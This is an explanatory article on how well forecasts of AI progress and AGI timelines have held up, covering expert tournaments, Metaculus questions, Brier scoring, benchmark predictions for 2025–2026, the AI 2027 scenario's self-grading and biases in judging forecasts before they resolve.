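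Forecasts of opinion are also easy to misreport, as the institute found in 2025. Its first wave described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, but Murphy and colleagues at first reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would be the closest match.

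Readers on an online forum pointed out that an expected share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose one panelist is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both should answer 23%, although the first thinks "rapid" has no chance of winning a majority and the second gives it a 23% chance. The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

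The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids this mistake because it asks panelists to estimate the probability that more than half the panel will agree. Since they were forecasting that agreement, "80% chance of AGI before 2100" is still an inaccurate summary.

Good Judgment, a company that supplies superforecasters, objected to another of the institute's summaries, a post about when AI would beat superforecasters. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argued that the post left out nuance that was in the full report. The company has an obvious interest in the subject, but anyone who plans to rely on a LEAP number should read the original question first.

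### A tournament with rewards for persuasion

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. It had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts.
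3. The organisers merged these teams, so that the two kinds of forecaster had to discuss their differences.
4. Each team read another team's forecasts and arguments, and its members could revise their own.

Participants could win prizes for good written reasons as well as for accurate forecasts. The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so it used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030, as Hadshar explains. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The closer those predictions were to the others' actual forecasts, the better the score.

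Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to understand views they don't share, but it can't detect a mistake everyone makes. It may also reward familiarity with the other forecasters. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them knew from earlier discussions. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

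The prizes and months of discussion did little to bring the groups together. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. (The question also counted a fall in the human population to below 5,000.)

Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only a little of this. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070.

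| Median chance of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without assuming AGI | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| Assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |

If the groups had disagreed mainly about timing, the assumption should have brought them much closer together. The comparison is rough because only 78 superforecasters and about 20 AI experts answered, and the definition of extinction was slightly different.

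The teams argued about whether existing techniques suffice. According to Hadshar, one of the main arguments against advanced AI arriving in time was that scaling might stop working, so new breakthroughs would be needed. Others replied that scaling might continue and that recent progress had been faster than predicted. Nothing in those five months could settle the question, which probably helps explain why so few people changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions, so later events haven't shown which group to trust either.

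A tournament takes months of many people's time, so it isn't worth running just to get another date for AGI. It makes more sense when most of the questions will have answers within a year or two, or when the sponsor mainly wants the arguments. Organisers could pay each side to find events in the next year on which their predictions differ. That might produce less agreement during the tournament, but the outcomes would give both sides a reason to change their minds later.

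### Open platforms

Anyone can make a forecast on the website Metaculus and change it at any time. The site combines recent forecasts into a median, which is free to read and can change within days of news. It has two well-known AGI questions, each about when a single system will be able to pass four tests.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A basic Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a person | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the system |
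| Language or knowledge | 90% on sentences where common sense shows what a pronoun refers to | At least 75% in every subject of the MMLU knowledge test, and 90% on average |
| Mathematics or programming | Better than 75% of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American admissions test | 90% on interview-level programming problems, with one attempt at each |
| Learning or physical skill | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a complicated model car from written instructions |
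| Median date, July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

By late July, about 1,800 people had made a forecast on the first question and about 1,900 on the second. In March, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was September 2032, so the date hardly moved in four months of rapid progress. One possible reason is that better language models do little to speed up the development of a robot that can build a model car.

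The October 2032 date is about 25 years earlier than the panel's overall 50% date, but much of that gap comes from their different definitions. A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most jobs, let alone every desk job as well as a leading professional. A system could also meet the LEAP definition without being able to build the car. Precise tests make a question easier to settle, but forecasters may be predicting when a system will pass the hardest test instead of when it will reach general intelligence.

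Participants on open platforms are also self-selected, and those who come to a forecasting site to discuss AGI may expect it sooner than other people do. They also have less incentive to be careful about distant dates than about near ones. In the autumn 2026 Metaculus Cup, Metaculus (2026) offered a $5,000 prize pool for forecasts on topical questions over about four months, whereas someone who is wrong about 2032 may not find out for years. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that forecasts on four platforms generally matched how often events happened, but those forecasts were made hours to years ahead, not decades.

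Some of the forecasters are now AI systems. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In a separate contest that summer, Metaculus's ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots, but by a margin far too small to be statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

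AI forecasters could make good forecasts much cheaper. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, while an AI can answer a question immediately. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The formula for the sufficiency claim needs two sets of conditional dates, and it would be safer to get those from people until newer AI forecasters do well on such questions.

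## Scoring experts against what happened

Anyone who pays forecasters for accuracy, or wants to give the accurate ones more weight, needs a way to measure it. For questions with a yes-or-no answer, the usual measure is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

(p − o)²

A lower score is better. When an event happens, someone who gave it a 10% chance scores (0.10 − 1)², or 0.81, and someone who gave it 25% scores 0.56. When it doesn't happen, they score 0.01 and 0.06. A person who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

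Forecasters get their best expected score under this rule by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes that an event has a 25% chance can expect to score 0.19 by saying so, compared with 0.21 for saying 10% and 0.25 for saying 50%. The rule's main weakness is that it barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If the event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% score 0.98 and 1.00, although the second gave the event a tenth of the probability. The logarithmic score, which is −ln *p* for an event that happens, separates them better, at 4.6 and 6.9.

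It takes many questions to tell skill from luck. Suppose each event in a series has a 25% chance of happening, independent of the others. One forecaster always says 25% and another always says 10%. The first forecaster's average advantage is about 0.02 per question, and it takes roughly 130 questions for that advantage to be twice its standard error.

### The 2022 tournament, three years later

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate of these groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of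 participants.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The last row shows the average Brier scores when each result is treated as a yes-or-no event.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
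| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the IMO | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average probability** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |
| **Average Brier score** | **0.82** | **0.58** |

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that was likely to misjudge all four.

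The experts' advantage over superforecasters on AI didn't extend to climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. Because experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general optimism about technology instead of a better understanding of AI.

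Individual forecasters in either group also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, which suits both methods. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

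The institute found no link between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With only 38 questions, many of them not about AI, the study could have missed a modest link. Still, it gives no reason to prefer the long-run views of either the sceptics or the people who expect drastic change.

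More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he hasn't, the two forecasts will score 0.0001 and 0.0081, which would barely separate the groups. If he has, they will score 0.98 and 0.83.

An earlier contest had also found that forecasters underestimated AI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, commissioned forecasts of four benchmarks through the platform Hypermind. He recalls in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that the first year's results were far higher than the forecasters had thought likely. He then registered his own forecasts. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, his forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, meaning their probabilities best matched how often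 the predicted outcomes occurred. Hypermind's superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and superforecasters were still doing so in the second year.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead claims that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. But for the first year, Steinhardt had only anecdotal evidence about experts, including his own expectations.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

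People who follow AI closely did better at predicting 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people. The website AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they were far from typical of AI researchers.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
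|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

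The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the forecast for SWE-bench was too high. The largest miss was revenue, which was nearly double the forecast. Many respondents who explained their reasoning expected it to grow two- or threefold in a year, but it grew almost fivefold.

They also gave probabilities of 60%, 65% and 30% that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels for cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so their average Brier score was 0.26, about what they would have scored by answering 50% each time.

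The respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others did. Those with later dates were slightly more accurate overall, but chance could explain the difference. This agrees with the tournament's result. A person can predict next year's benchmark scores well and still be badly wrong about when AGI will arrive, because that forecast also requires judging how benchmark scores relate to general intelligence.

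The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted slower progress, judging by the forecasts of Todd, who joined it in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average for every group on the panel. AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

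Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also thought in percentage points. When a benchmark score rises by a constant factor each year, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects the same number of points each year will end up too low. Scores can't keep multiplying this way near 100%, but the pattern describes the early part of the curve well.

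The panel seems to have relied on the slower trend for its forecast of METR's time horizon too. In the spring 2026 survey that also asked about AGI, panelists forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would reach that year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, while the survey was still open.

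The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, so the experts' median implied that it would double about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate. Doubling every four months would have brought it to about 6.4 hours by December, and Todd forecast six. Here too, the experts would probably have done better by extending the recent trend.

### The mathematics forecasts

One forecast in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 may have been off by much more. Todd reports that respondents' median estimate for when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) dates the claimed proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, to November 20. If either result is correct, the median estimate was about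 28 years too late.

Other forecasters expected such a result sooner, but few expected it this soon. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, which would give him a Brier score of 0.86. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict something like this in July 2025, but Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

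The same survey's combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042, 12 years before the median date for solving the mathematical problem. AI Impacts combined the HLMI answers by averaging curves, so the two dates aren't strictly comparable. But respondents seem to have expected machines to do every ordinary human task before solving a problem that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. Machines now appear to have solved the problem first, so its early solution doesn't show that HLMI will also come 28 years early.

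Researchers had also misjudged much easier milestones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that in mid-2022 AI Impacts' respondents thought it would take years for AI to write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT came out a few months later.

### Grading a forecast before its final date

A detailed scenario can be partly right, and its authors can check it as events unfold. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's forecasts with events and found that progress on the measurable forecasts was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, changes the scenario expected to take a year take about 18 months. In July they raised the estimate to roughly 75%, or 16 months.

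| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| An AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI, by October 2025 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Todd supplies the 2026 figures, and the others come from Lifland and Kokotajlo, who were grading their own predictions. They published the predictions and their calculations, but the overall grade depends on how they average. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, depending on the method. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was 84%. They considered averaging by category a better guide.

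The same measure can make *AI 2027* look accurate or inaccurate, depending on which forecast it is compared with. The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

Meanwhile, the forecasters changed their dates in both directions. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that Kokotajlo had moved his prediction later, to "around 2030". By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved his median for the automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

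One reason was that METR's horizon appeared to be doubling every four months or so, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, which removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months. He made that change because of his impression of one new model, Claude Opus 4.6.

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR's estimate was right, AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. So although events had been moving at 65% of the predicted pace in February, by November they may have been ahead of the scenario on one important measure. Zvi complained that many of the November revisions responded to evidence people should have considered months earlier.

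A rough test of this complaint is whether forecasters can predict the direction of their next revision. If they use all the available evidence, they shouldn't be able to, because any change they expect should already be in the forecast. The AI Futures dates do better on this test than the AI Impacts surveys, in which the HLMI date has moved earlier in each new survey. Three moves in the same direction could be chance, but we would also expect them if respondents react too slowly to new evidence.

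In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing AGI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and how fast developers would get it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she correctly predicted that more computing would drive progress, but her date for AGI, in the 2050s, was about 20 years too late.

Small differences in growth rates can have this effect. Suppose AGI requires a trillion times today's effective computing. Reaching that level takes 30 years if effective computing grows 2.5-fold each year, and 17 if it grows fivefold. But nobody can score Cotra's date against the arrival of AGI yet. Astral Codex Ten is comparing her forecast with newer forecasts, which could be wrong.

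### Predictions that came too early

Forecasters have also expected too much, especially in the field's first decades. The researchers who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, expected ten people to make "a significant advance" in two months on problems such as machine language use, according to Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*. In 1965 Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

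The wider field was more cautious. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Few expected it within ten years, and the rest were split among 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. The middle answer was about 50 years, or 2022, which has passed without AGI by most definitions but was far closer than Simon's date. People remember the boldest predictions, so famous ones are a poor guide to what most experts think.

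Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). About a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed looked much like newer ones. This suggests that many people choose a date near enough to be exciting but far enough away that they won't soon be proved wrong.

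Armstrong and Sotala's collection probably over-represents early dates, since people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a prediction. Surveys don't have quite the same problem. The expected wait for HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys has fallen sharply, so respondents weren't just repeating "in 20 years". But the latest figure, 18 years, is in the range Armstrong and Sotala found, which is a reason to be careful with it.

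AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks more recent claims. By September it had graded five of its 11 predictions, and four had failed. The failures include Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The one success was AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win gold at the IMO by 2025, the result superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

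The fourth failure depends heavily on the grading rule. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The number of American radiologists rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. His career advice was clearly bad, but AI Forecast Ledger graded whether AI had displaced radiologists, while Hinton had predicted how well deep learning would perform. Employment figures can't test that prediction, since a hospital may need more radiologists even if software reads some scans better.

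Todd judges company leaders less harshly than AI Forecast Ledger does. He finds that when they promised something within six months, anyone who expected it in six to 18 months would have done well. Both assessments can be right, because a yes-or-no grade treats a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true. AI Forecast Ledger also selects the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than the same people's average forecast.

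### The bias from early resolution

These track records cover only questions that events have already settled, which aren't a fair sample. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a 50% chance of happening within ten years, using the exponential curve from the earlier examples. On that curve, each has a 13% chance of happening within two years. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, about 13 milestones will happen in that time, all at least eight years before their 50% date. A reviewer who looked only at those 13 would conclude that the forecaster's dates were far too late.

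The record can also be unfair to optimists. If a prediction that something would happen by 2025 has failed, its date was too early, whereas a forecast of 2054 can have failed by late 2026 only if the event came sooner than predicted. A list of failed company promises and a list of milestones that arrived decades earlier than forecast can therefore both be accurate, but neither shows whether forecasters in general are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

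The remedy is to score the probabilities forecasters gave for a fixed date, and to include the milestones that AI didn't reach by then. In the example above, the forecaster gave each of the 100 milestones a 13% chance of being reached within two years, and AI reached 13, so the forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

The tournament's benchmark questions asked about scores on set dates, so they largely avoid this bias. The IMO question asked for a year, and it could be resolved by mid-2025 only because AI had already won gold. Excluding it raises the average probability from 10% to 12% for superforecasters and from 25% to 30% for experts, so early resolution explains little of that underestimate. It is a bigger problem for the mathematics forecasts, where people noticed the question because something had happened. It also affects any October review of year-end forecasts, because forecasts that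 scores have already passed count as misses while the rest remain open.

### From benchmarks to jobs and growth

Even a fair score for experts' benchmark forecasts wouldn't be a fair score for their AGI forecasts, because AI companies can train directly for tests with clear answers. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that about five years ago, OpenAI's researchers celebrated when a model scored 55% on school arithmetic problems, while children aged nine to 12 scored 60%. The article attributes the rapid improvement since then partly to mathematical answers being clearly right or wrong. Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics may have underestimated that advantage, which is missing in many jobs.

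Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, similarly objects that METR's time horizon uses only software tasks and that its 50% version lets a model fail half the time. He proposes a different kind of test, such as watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because software has to mark them automatically. He found much shorter horizons in real work at OpenAI and Google, which supports his argument. If that is right, forecasters can underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks and still overestimate how well it will do people's jobs.

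Forecasts of AI's economic effects have a mixed record. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. But most also expected no large effect on total output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared.

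These results are compatible because revenue can grow very fast from a small base. A hundred billion dollars is about a third of one percent of American GDP. The commentator Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, and finds the lack of economic disruption all the more puzzling. Predictions about AI's capabilities therefore need separate scores from predictions about its economic effects.

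Some of the economic forecasts will take years to settle. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a 2026 study in which economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public estimated growth under different scenarios for AI in 2030. With moderate progress, they expected AI to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Even with rapid progress, only people in the AI industry expected growth of more than 4% a year. These are forecasts, so they can't yet count as evidence that AI's effects will be small.

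*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for different kinds of forecaster. Those records would be more relevant to AGI if many questions were about ordinary work. For example, organisers could ask what share of a law firm's contract reviews an AI will complete without correction by a fixed date. Lawyers would judge the work without knowing who did it. Forecasters would get a score whether or not the AI succeeded, and several years of questions could be enough to tell skill from luck.
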